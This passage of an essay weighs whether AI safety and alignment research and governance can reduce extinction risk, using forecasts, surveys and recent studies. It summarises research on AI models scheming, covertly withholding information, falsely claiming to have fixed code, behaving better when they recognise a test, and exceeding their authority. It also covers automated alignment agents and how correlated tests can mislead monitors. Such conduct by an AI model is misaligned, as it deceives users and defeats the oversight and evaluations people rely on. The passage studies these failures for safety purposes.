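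Estimates of the risk have to rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. Few succeeded, although the organisers offered money for it. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.49–10% for the experts' median and 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters'. It also reports that college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the tournament's researchers worded the question.

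More recent forecasts are no closer together. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without specifying a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

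Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show who is right about small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably with a standard scoring rule that the first is better.

This example exaggerates the difficulty. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. But the larger objection is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction, just as a good record of predicting elections wouldn't be enough reason to believe someone's prediction of an alien landing.

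### What defenders of forecasting reply

Defenders of these forecasts answer that anyone who recommends a policy is already making a forecast, often in vague words such as "unlikely". Numbers let people see how far they disagree and what would change their minds. Policymakers have to divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI whether or not each has a good reference class.

Defenders of the risk estimates also point out that forecasters can do well on events that look unique. On Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, defenders chose this single success afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that past events help with forecasts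 of wars and treaties, but they think extinction from AI is much less like anything in the record.

Defenders of numerical estimates are right that a number exposes disagreement better than a vague word does, but this doesn't show that 3% is a better estimate of the risk than 0.38%. A skeptic can therefore keep most of Narayanan and Kapoor's critique, provided they also apply it to their own estimate of what work would achieve.

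### Asking the same of the low-tractability verdict

The skeptic seems to have better reference classes, since people often start research programmes and we can count how many succeed. Analysts used past results to forecast the value of a psychology project to develop an online exercise that makes people more helpful. They predicted the exercise's effect from 30 results in earlier studies and its cost from a funder's past grants. Their forecast of the benefit per dollar was about five times as high as their later assessment of what the project produced. That is close by the standards of extinction forecasts, but the test covered only one project, and the same team made both estimates.

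Policies have track records too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 measures, which researchers used to test a way of scoring forecasters before the outcome is known.

These base rates may support the belief that a research programme will probably fail, but they can't support a figure as low as the skeptic's. Suppose that a successful programme would remove the whole risk. To be 95% confident, from frequencies alone, that fewer than one programme in 4,000 succeeds, you would need to see about 12,000 similar programmes, all of them failures. If success would remove only a tenth of the risk, you would still need about 1,200. No one has a record of that many failures on problems resembling AI safety, and in most fields some programmes succeed.

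Estimates that safety work can achieve little have no firmer basis in theory than forecasts of extinction. Engineers can calculate how far a spacecraft will push an asteroid, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reported that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI systems. That finding counts against claims that research has made us safe, but it doesn't show that research can achieve little, because a method can lower a risk without guaranteeing safety, as seat belts do. To show that, a skeptic would need a theory that puts an upper limit on how much such methods help. An impossibility proof would set that limit, but nobody has one.

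The clearest advantage of estimates of what work can achieve is that the people making them can build a track record. Researchers can predict that a method will find a flaw someone has hidden in a model, run the experiment and learn within months whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason, since a forecaster who does well on several has shown a relevant skill.

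Results on AI milestones so far give reason to doubt confident predictions of little progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This error was about AI capabilities, and experts may be better or worse at predicting safety research. A skeptic who had correctly predicted, in scored forecasts, that safety experiments would fail would have much better support than one who relies on general pessimism.

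### From a successful experiment to a lower risk

If a new training method halves the rate at which a model deceives its users in tests, anyone can repeat the tests to check the result. But to estimate how much the method lowers extinction risk, you need to know how much of the risk comes from the kind of deception tested, whether the method will still work on far more capable systems, and whether developers will use it. No one has ever applied a safety method to a system much more intelligent than its designers, so there are no past cases to show whether the method will still work, and no theory can predict it either.

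We couldn't measure a programme's effect on the risk directly either. If a programme reduced a 10% risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%, you would need about 1.4 million worlds with the programme and another 1.4 million without it to detect the difference by the usual standards of a clinical trial.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to predictions of extinction, saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they become like religious arguments. The claim that a billion dollars of research would leave the risk almost unchanged is also unfalsifiable, at least until someone says which experimental results would count against it.

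Estimates of what work can achieve are better grounded than estimates of the risk only as far as the experimental result. An advocate who says that a programme would remove 1% of the risk has probably guessed how that result carries over to extinction risk. But the skeptic can't assume that an effect is close to zero because its size is unknown. If halving deception in tests might remove anything from a thousandth to a quarter of the risk, even the lowest figure is four times the skeptic's limit. To get below the limit, the skeptic has to argue that success in experiments has almost no bearing on the real danger, which is a substantial claim about how advanced AI would behave.

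Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters, which pushes risk estimates up. A similar bias probably affects estimates of how useful safety work is. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If others feel the same, a survey of safety researchers will miss most of the people who concluded that the work was futile. This is a good reason to lower insiders' estimates of the work's usefulness, though it doesn't show by how much.

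### What AI researchers think of the work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a wider group, people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In its late-2023 survey, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted. Some of them read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system may pursue its stated goal to the letter and produce a result nobody intended. They then compared this problem with others in AI. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

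This looks like the skeptic's position, and some readers took it that way. A commenter on thezvi, a newsletter that covers AI, suggested the researchers may think alignment is intractable, either for now or intrinsically. In the discussion of *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, someone quoted Hamming's rule that a problem is important only if you have a reasonable attack on it. But that rule doesn't fit the answers well, since most of these researchers did call the problem important. They may also have thought that the danger was distant, or that other problems in AI were just as worthwhile. Rating a problem no more valuable than others in AI doesn't mean that work on it achieves almost nothing.

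The trend since 2016 also suggests that researchers can consider the problem hard without considering work on it futile. Grace and colleagues report that researchers came to rate Russell's problem as both harder and more urgent. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 70%. Someone who thought the research was useless would probably not want more of it. However, AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, to include making systems easier to interpret and policy research on maximising AI's benefits, and a respondent could want more of those without expecting any effect on extinction.

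In September 2026, AI Impacts announced a newer round of its survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their views don't reflect later developments in AI. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. The median respondent gave a 10% probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier, and 72% of respondents wanted more safety research.

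The same researchers worried more about other harms. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Half of them still gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, so this ranking doesn't show that they thought it very unlikely. The question about concern didn't separate likelihood, severity and what anyone can do about each harm, so they may have been thinking of any of these.

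Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys like the one by AI Impacts, because combining unsupported guesses doesn't produce a supported one. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that respondents considered extinction-like outcomes in more than one way and gave similar answers. That shows some consistency but not accuracy. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and respondents had presumably thought even less about what a billion dollars of safety research would do.

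Specialists' views of further work can also change quickly. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job one December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both had become optimistic, and Garriga-Alonso thinks current strategies will be enough. He agrees with the skeptic that more speculative alignment work would add little, but the skeptic's reason is that little can be done about the risk.

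### Putting numbers on effectiveness

A forecaster who estimates the risk both with and without some measure is also estimating what the measure achieves, but many give only one of the two figures. Williams's 70% is for a world without regulation or a slowdown, so he presumably thinks these would help, but we can't tell from that figure how much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nine of whom said they worked at leading AI companies. As reported by NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if no more safeguards are introduced. Even with a matching figure for a world with more safeguards, we would learn little about extinction, because a measure could prevent costly cyberattacks and do nothing to stop an AI takeover.

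Economists who need a number for how effective the work is have had to assume one. In a rough calculation, Jones finds it plausible that spending 1% more over perhaps ten years would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current size. If the world would otherwise spend a total of a billion dollars over those years, and this relationship holds as spending grows, a second billion would remove about 0.7% of the risk, almost thirty times the skeptic's limit.

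Jones's full model instead assumes that spending a year of American GDP removes a quarter of the risk, and that the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones. American GDP is about 29 trillion dollars, so the first billion would remove only about 0.0012% of the risk, a twentieth of the skeptic's limit. At his central estimate of a 1% risk, that billion would save roughly 1,000 lives worldwide in expectation, at a million dollars per life, compared with 5,000 dollars per life for the health programmes.

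The two assumptions differ by a factor of almost 600 at this level of spending. They agree only if the world would already spend a total of around 850 billion dollars over the ten years. Jones designed neither to predict the effect of the next billion dollars, so the gap isn't a contradiction in his paper, but it shows that we learn little about the next billion from a model that fixes the effect of trillions. In Stanford GSB (2026), Jones says he can't give the exact amount society should spend, but is sure it is far more than at present. A skeptic can use Jones's own curve to argue that an international donor should spend the money elsewhere.

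The curve is probably too pessimistic about the first billion, since funders can start with the most promising projects, but it is hard to be more confident than that. Estimates of effectiveness vary at least as widely as the risk forecasts the skeptic wants to set aside, and the skeptic's limit is well within the range of those effectiveness estimates.

### Who has to justify their numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that the two sides don't need equally good evidence. In a footnote to their 2024 essay, they argue that people who use high estimates of the risk to call for limits on freedom must justify those estimates and show that they aren't inflated. They say that reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk are irrelevant until someone uses a low estimate to argue for restrictions.

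This is a sensible rule for coercive policies, since "some experts say 10%" is a poor explanation for a government to give people whose freedom it limits. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that the uncertainty applies to their position too, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. The objection is fair, because their claim about restrictions is also an estimate of what an intervention would do, and it has no better reference class, theory or track record for its last step. They could drop the claim and keep the rule, which requires only that the case for restrictions is unproven.

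Without that claim, though, the rule covers only when governments may restrict people, not what restrictions would achieve. A skeptic who says that restrictions would barely reduce the risk still needs evidence.

The rule applies even less to research funding, which restricts nobody. A billion dollars of American government spending on alignment research would cost about 3 dollars per person, and governments routinely fund research that may fail. The more people are asked to give up, the stronger the evidence they can reasonably demand. Spending 15.8% of GDP, the optimal share in Jones's model, would cost each American more than 13,000 dollars a year, and at that price taxpayers could insist on much better estimates than anyone now has.

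A donor might still say that alignment researchers should have to show that their work does more good than malaria nets, whose results people have measured. This is the skeptic's best argument from the burden of proof, and many careful donors do prefer measured results. But a donor could prefer strong evidence even while believing that alignment research would probably save more people per dollar. The same preference would also count against work on mass surveillance, where nobody can easily measure how much harm a campaign prevents.

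A skeptic who wants to defend a very low estimate could start by saying what would change it. If they see a 1% chance that the next few years of experiments will persuade them that a billion dollars removes 5% of the risk, their estimate should already be at least 0.05%, twice their limit, provided they don't expect the work to do harm. To stay below the limit, they must be more than 99.5% sure that no such result will appear.

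## Whether alignment research can do anything useful now

A skeptic who is almost sure that no experiment in the next few years will raise their estimate needs a reason. The usual reason is that the AI system that might kill everyone doesn't exist yet, so researchers can't experiment on it, and people who later have such a system will know far more.

### The argument from prematurity

Andrew Ng gave this argument its best-known form in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from that February, he said he saw no realistic path from the AI he was building to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about. In remarks reproduced by *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI), he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He said people may be dying of pollution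 there in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." By December he was using Alpha Centauri as his example instead of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

Ng's argument is close to the pure tractability defence, because he grants that the deaths would matter and objects only that working to prevent them would achieve nothing yet. But he also guessed that the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away. In 2023 he questioned the danger itself, writing in his newsletter, The Batch, that he found the arguments for extinction vague.

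In a 2024 post on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared calls for urgent work on controlling advanced AI to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that it would have been hard to make such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, yet engineers later did so. He still thinks the AI systems that could matter will be of a different kind from large language models, which he does not regard as a viable path to human-level AI, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026).

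LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have inspected a turbine blade, but engineers were already using wind tunnels and testing how much load a wing could bear, and the designers of jets needed both. Jets also became safe partly because people investigated accidents, which nobody could do after extinction. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, for example, investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a tank of water until they found that the metal had fatigued.

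Hanson's argument for saving money depends on long timelines, but his point that people learn to control a technology by seeing it at work does not. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agrees that anything as big as AI deserves a fair amount of effort, but he objects to making that effort long before anyone knows how the systems are built, how they fit into the economy or on what terms people buy them. People now know a good deal of this about today's systems. His objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019 if dangerous AI will descend from these systems, but about as strong as before if LeCun is right that it won't.

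Other skeptics expect a warning before AI could cause extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that unknowns multiply so quickly that planning far ahead is impractical. They also describe "checkpoints" on any path to extinction. For example, an AI would depend on people until machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people would notice that happening. Like Ng, they doubt the danger itself, and consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They still want some research to continue, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems.

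A checkpoint helps only if researchers can finish the necessary work between the warning and the danger. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence, in which case there is no time to waste. He is less convincing when he answers the claim that safety work is impossible without a superintelligent system to test. He replies that researchers have published a lot of it, but this shows only that people can write about the problem, which skeptics don't dispute.

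### Which work is better done early

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts part of the case for waiting. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another danger was greater, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

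Other kinds of work are also more useful when done early. A movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes less effort if it finds out sooner. Skills and political influence are worth more to people who have longer to use them. An hour spent recruiting others, who then recruit more, could produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to happen in sequence, with each step building on the one before. Ord was least sure about the need for sequential research, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

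Ord therefore recommended recruiting, training and choosing a direction first, and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. He made an exception for early experiments that would show whether a risk was credible, win the subject academic respect or attract people to it. A skeptic can use Ord to argue that a particular research project is premature, but not that nothing useful can be done now, because he thought recruitment might be ten times as valuable early as late. To reach that conclusion, the skeptic would also have to argue that the recruits will fail too.

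Ord's advice also depended on its date. He used a survey whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, his own median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years. He doesn't expect the uncertainty to clear up before it arrives.

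These estimates remove most of the financial reason for waiting. Suppose money becomes useless for safety research once transformative AI arrives. At a 5% real return, a fund grows by 28% in five years, but Ord's estimate implies a one-in-five chance that it will be too late to spend the money by then. The expected amount of useful money is therefore 1.02 times what the donor started with. If the donor waits until 2038, it falls to 0.9 times that starting amount. A donor could hope for more than 5%, perhaps by investing in AI companies, but otherwise the case for waiting depends on how much more productive later research will be.

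### An experiment on scheming

Researchers can test whether alignment research is premature by checking whether experiments on existing systems teach them anything about the behaviour they fear. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The study examined scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Since nobody can observe a secret aim directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

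Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Various researchers had built these tests using different methods, so that the models would face situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

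The training worked less well on conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and does not fully understand why this reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models could tell when someone was testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. The training against scheming also made the models more aware of tests, so an unknown part of the 97% may come from models behaving well because they recognised a test. More generally, a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it better look the same from outside.

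The result is therefore weak evidence that the training would prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI also had no evidence that the models it had released could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, so the researchers were studying a milder form of the problem. But they did have something to study. They had an approach, a reason to expect it to work in new situations, and a test that could have shown it didn't work, which is more than the teleportation researcher has. They also learned that models' awareness of being tested distorts the results, which later researchers will need to know.

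Waiting could make this research harder. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the present as a window in which models are capable enough to show scheming but not advanced enough to hide it completely. Ng and LeCun assume that the problem will be easier to study once the system exists. That is true of turbine blades, which behave the same way during an inspection, but it may not be true of models that can hide scheming.

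### Newer models and harder tests

OpenAI found that models became more aware of being tested after ordinary capability training as well as after training against scheming, and it expects this to continue if companies keep using present methods. A test that gave useful results in 2025 may therefore reveal less about a later model, so the time for doing this research may be limited.

Much of the 2025 study also depended on reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI has since said that reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. Ord considers readable reasoning extraordinarily lucky for safety. Wiblin reports that Ord thinks research that makes reasoning unreadable in exchange for a significant gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done. If Ord is right, persuading companies to keep reasoning readable is useful and urgent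 work.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authority. A skeptic can fairly say that after years of alignment research, one of the richest AI companies could not get its newest model to keep to its instructions. But the case also counts against the claim that nobody can recognise a problem, because OpenAI found one in testing and acted on it before release. One detection is not enough to estimate how many problems such tests miss.

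### When AI agents do the research

By August 2026, AI agents were doing some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

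Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to make shortcuts difficult. A separate program ran the tests, so the agents never saw the questions. The agents could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. These scores were combined over three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero overall.

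Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, the best method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered.

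For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

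The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate because the agents had benchmarks to aim at and someone had already worked out what each failure looks like. The small models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and are far weaker than the leading systems.

A smaller experiment came closer to the case that matters, where a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests, which removes one of the doubts about the scheming study. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used to calculate the final score, and the early model had already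 had some alignment training. The two models also scored nearly the same on an index of general capability (156 and 158), so the result is only weak evidence about supervising something much more intelligent.

### Work now or leave it to the machines

Automated research supports a new version of the argument for waiting. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers 150 dollars an hour, while an agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, excluding the chips it used for training. If agents keep improving, a donor might do better by waiting until agents can complete a century of research in a month. *Which questions can't we punt?* makes a similar argument about research on strategy for the arrival of advanced AI. Its rough guess is that AI will multiply the capacity for such research a hundredfold in about five years. It lists the alignment of superintelligent AI among the areas where people should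 leave more of the questions for later.

A commenter replied that the prospect of later help from AI agents rules out today's work only if that help is certain. Suppose a billion dollars of alignment research today would remove 1% of extinction risk if nobody did the work later, and only a hundredth as much if AI agents did plenty of it in time. If the help has a 50% chance of arriving, today's research removes about 0.5% of the risk on average. At 90%, it still removes about 0.11%, more than four times the skeptic's limit of 0.024%. To get below that limit, the skeptic would have to be almost 99% sure of the help. The commenter doubted that anyone could often be more than 90% sure, because outsiders may not have access to the best systems, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. One of the essay's defenders thought that higher confidence was sometimes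 reasonable.

Anyone that sure of the help expects alignment research to achieve a lot soon, so they can't also say that little can be done.

AI help with alignment research may also be least reliable where it matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research with clear criteria of success from tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can check whether a score on a deception benchmark has fallen, but they have no clear criteria for deciding what the lower score implies about a superintelligent system. Physicists believed in a light-carrying ether for much of the nineteenth century, and experiments eventually corrected them, but developers can't safely correct a mistaken belief that an AI is harmless by releasing it and watching.

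Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute also worry about how researchers add up evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. If it recognises all ten by the same clue, it will pass all or none, so its chance of passing all ten is still one in two. AI agents that share their training data may design many tests with the same blind spot, and people who have learned to trust the agents may not notice.

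This argument partly supports the skeptic, since research that produces false confidence could increase the risk. But it also weakens the case for leaving the work to machines. Before companies hand the research over, someone has to build varied tests and work out when to believe the results, which makes this work more urgent. There also seems to be plenty of other work to fund. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study in which agents outperformed people, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They have an interest in saying so, but anyone who claims the field has run out of projects would need evidence that they are wrong.

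### Safety gains that are really capability gains

A skeptic might also suspect that much apparent progress on safety is just general progress in AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on many capability tests into one score, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many safety benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could report progress on safety merely by building a more capable model. On other safety benchmarks, more capable models did worse. For instance, they had more knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

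That criticism was fair for comparisons between one generation of models and the next, but it applies less to the newer experiments, which compare the same model before and after a particular kind of training. Chen and colleagues checked only that their method didn't reduce capability, not whether it increased it, but half an hour of training on one chip is unlikely to have made a model much more capable. Capability can also increase while alignment gets worse. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. So a better benchmark score isn't necessarily the result of a capability gain, though researchers have to check each time.

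Alignment work can also make AI more capable, so that dangerous AI arrives sooner. Training models on human ratings, which began partly as safety research, helped turn them into popular products and attract investment. If a programme removes 0.5% of the risk but makes dangerous AI arrive a month earlier, and other people's safety work would have removed another 0.5% in that month, the programme has no net benefit. This is a good reason to avoid some projects, but a much weaker reason to avoid work on detecting deception, which helps developers less in building a better product and can lead them to hold one back, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did.

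If alignment research stopped, capability research would continue. Chen and colleagues worry that automated research will speed up capabilities more than alignment, because tests quickly reveal a model's abilities, while some failures may appear only after the model has worked independently for days.

### From a lower score to a lower extinction risk

Two people can agree that experiments show a method halves the failure it targets, and still disagree about how much it lowers extinction risk. The table gives invented figures for each person, on the assumption that a billion dollars of research would produce the method. Each figure is conditional on the rows above it.

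| Assumption | Hopeful researcher | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extinction risk that comes from this kind of failure | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the model also behaves better outside tests | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the method works on far more capable systems | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that developers use it, and would not have had it otherwise | 20% | 10% |
| Share of such failures that it then prevents | 50% | 50% |
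| **Share of extinction risk removed** | **0.5%** | **0.004%** |

The skeptic's estimate is a sixth of the 0.024% limit, and it doesn't depend on claiming that alignment is impossible. None of the figures behind it is absurd on its own. This is a more plausible way to reach a very low estimate than being certain that no solution exists. With this argument, the skeptic can also accept every number in the 2025 and 2026 studies.

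The skeptic and the researcher disagree most about far more capable systems. The skeptic can point out that the largest model in the main set of experiments by Chen and colleagues was only 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had trained, and that nobody has tested whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. The researcher can reply that the methods kept working as far as anyone checked. If dangerous AI will be a distant descendant of today's models, that is some evidence that the methods will work on it. If LeCun is right that it will come from a different kind of system, the methods may be useless, though lessons about how to test for deception could still apply.

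They also disagree about whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. The researcher might cite the ChatGPT-like conversations, where deception fell by half under more realistic conditions. The skeptic might cite the experiments with edited reasoning, where models behaved better when they thought about being tested. Both findings come from the same OpenAI project, and neither establishes whether the figure is 20% or 50%.

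The skeptic's estimate is sensitive to small doubts. It would reach the limit if the chance that the method works on far more capable systems were 12% instead of 2%. It would also reach the limit if the skeptic gave the hopeful researcher's whole column a 4% chance of being right. A skeptic who relies on this table therefore has to be more than 96% confident in their own figures over the researcher's, although there is little evidence for either set. They also have to show that no other use of the money, such as collecting evidence that would persuade developers to stop, does better.

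Researchers can collect evidence on the largest disagreement as companies release new models. They could train a method on one generation, predict how well it will work on the next, and publish the result either way. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for failures, using a forecaster that learns from earlier models to predict new failures. Several correct predictions in a row would make 2% hard to defend, while several wrong ones would support it. The record would extend only to the most capable system built so far, so the skeptic could still doubt that the method would work on the next one, but they would have past results to argue from.

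## Whether governance can reduce the risk

A safety method lowers extinction risk only if developers use it, and governments can require them to. Governments could also slow AI development, which would give researchers more time to find such a method if nobody has yet. Someone who has given up on alignment research therefore needs a separate reason to give up on AI governance. Narayanan and Kapoor give one, arguing in detail that governments can't keep powerful AI out of people's hands for long.

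### Restriction buys a few months

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on normal technology as one of the wisest things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with nuclear weapons.

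It is very hard to build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium. Even so, limiting the spread of these weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and rival states can match the leading models within months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, soon give the public similar abilities.

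A government that wanted to gain more than a few months would have to keep tightening its controls. It would start by limiting chip exports, then license models, and then restrict open-weight releases and even paid access to capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

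Measurements roughly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that open models are only months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Narrower tests suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Doubling the four-month average would still give a lag of only eight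 months.

Their claim about the bottleneck is weaker. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which inspectors can count. Some chips do get past the controls. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through another company, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. But the controls are weak partly by choice. The American government lets Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). These partly relaxed controls are poor evidence of what strict ones would do. Chip controls give governments more power over companies training the next leading model than over people using one that is already public.

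### From misuse to loss of control

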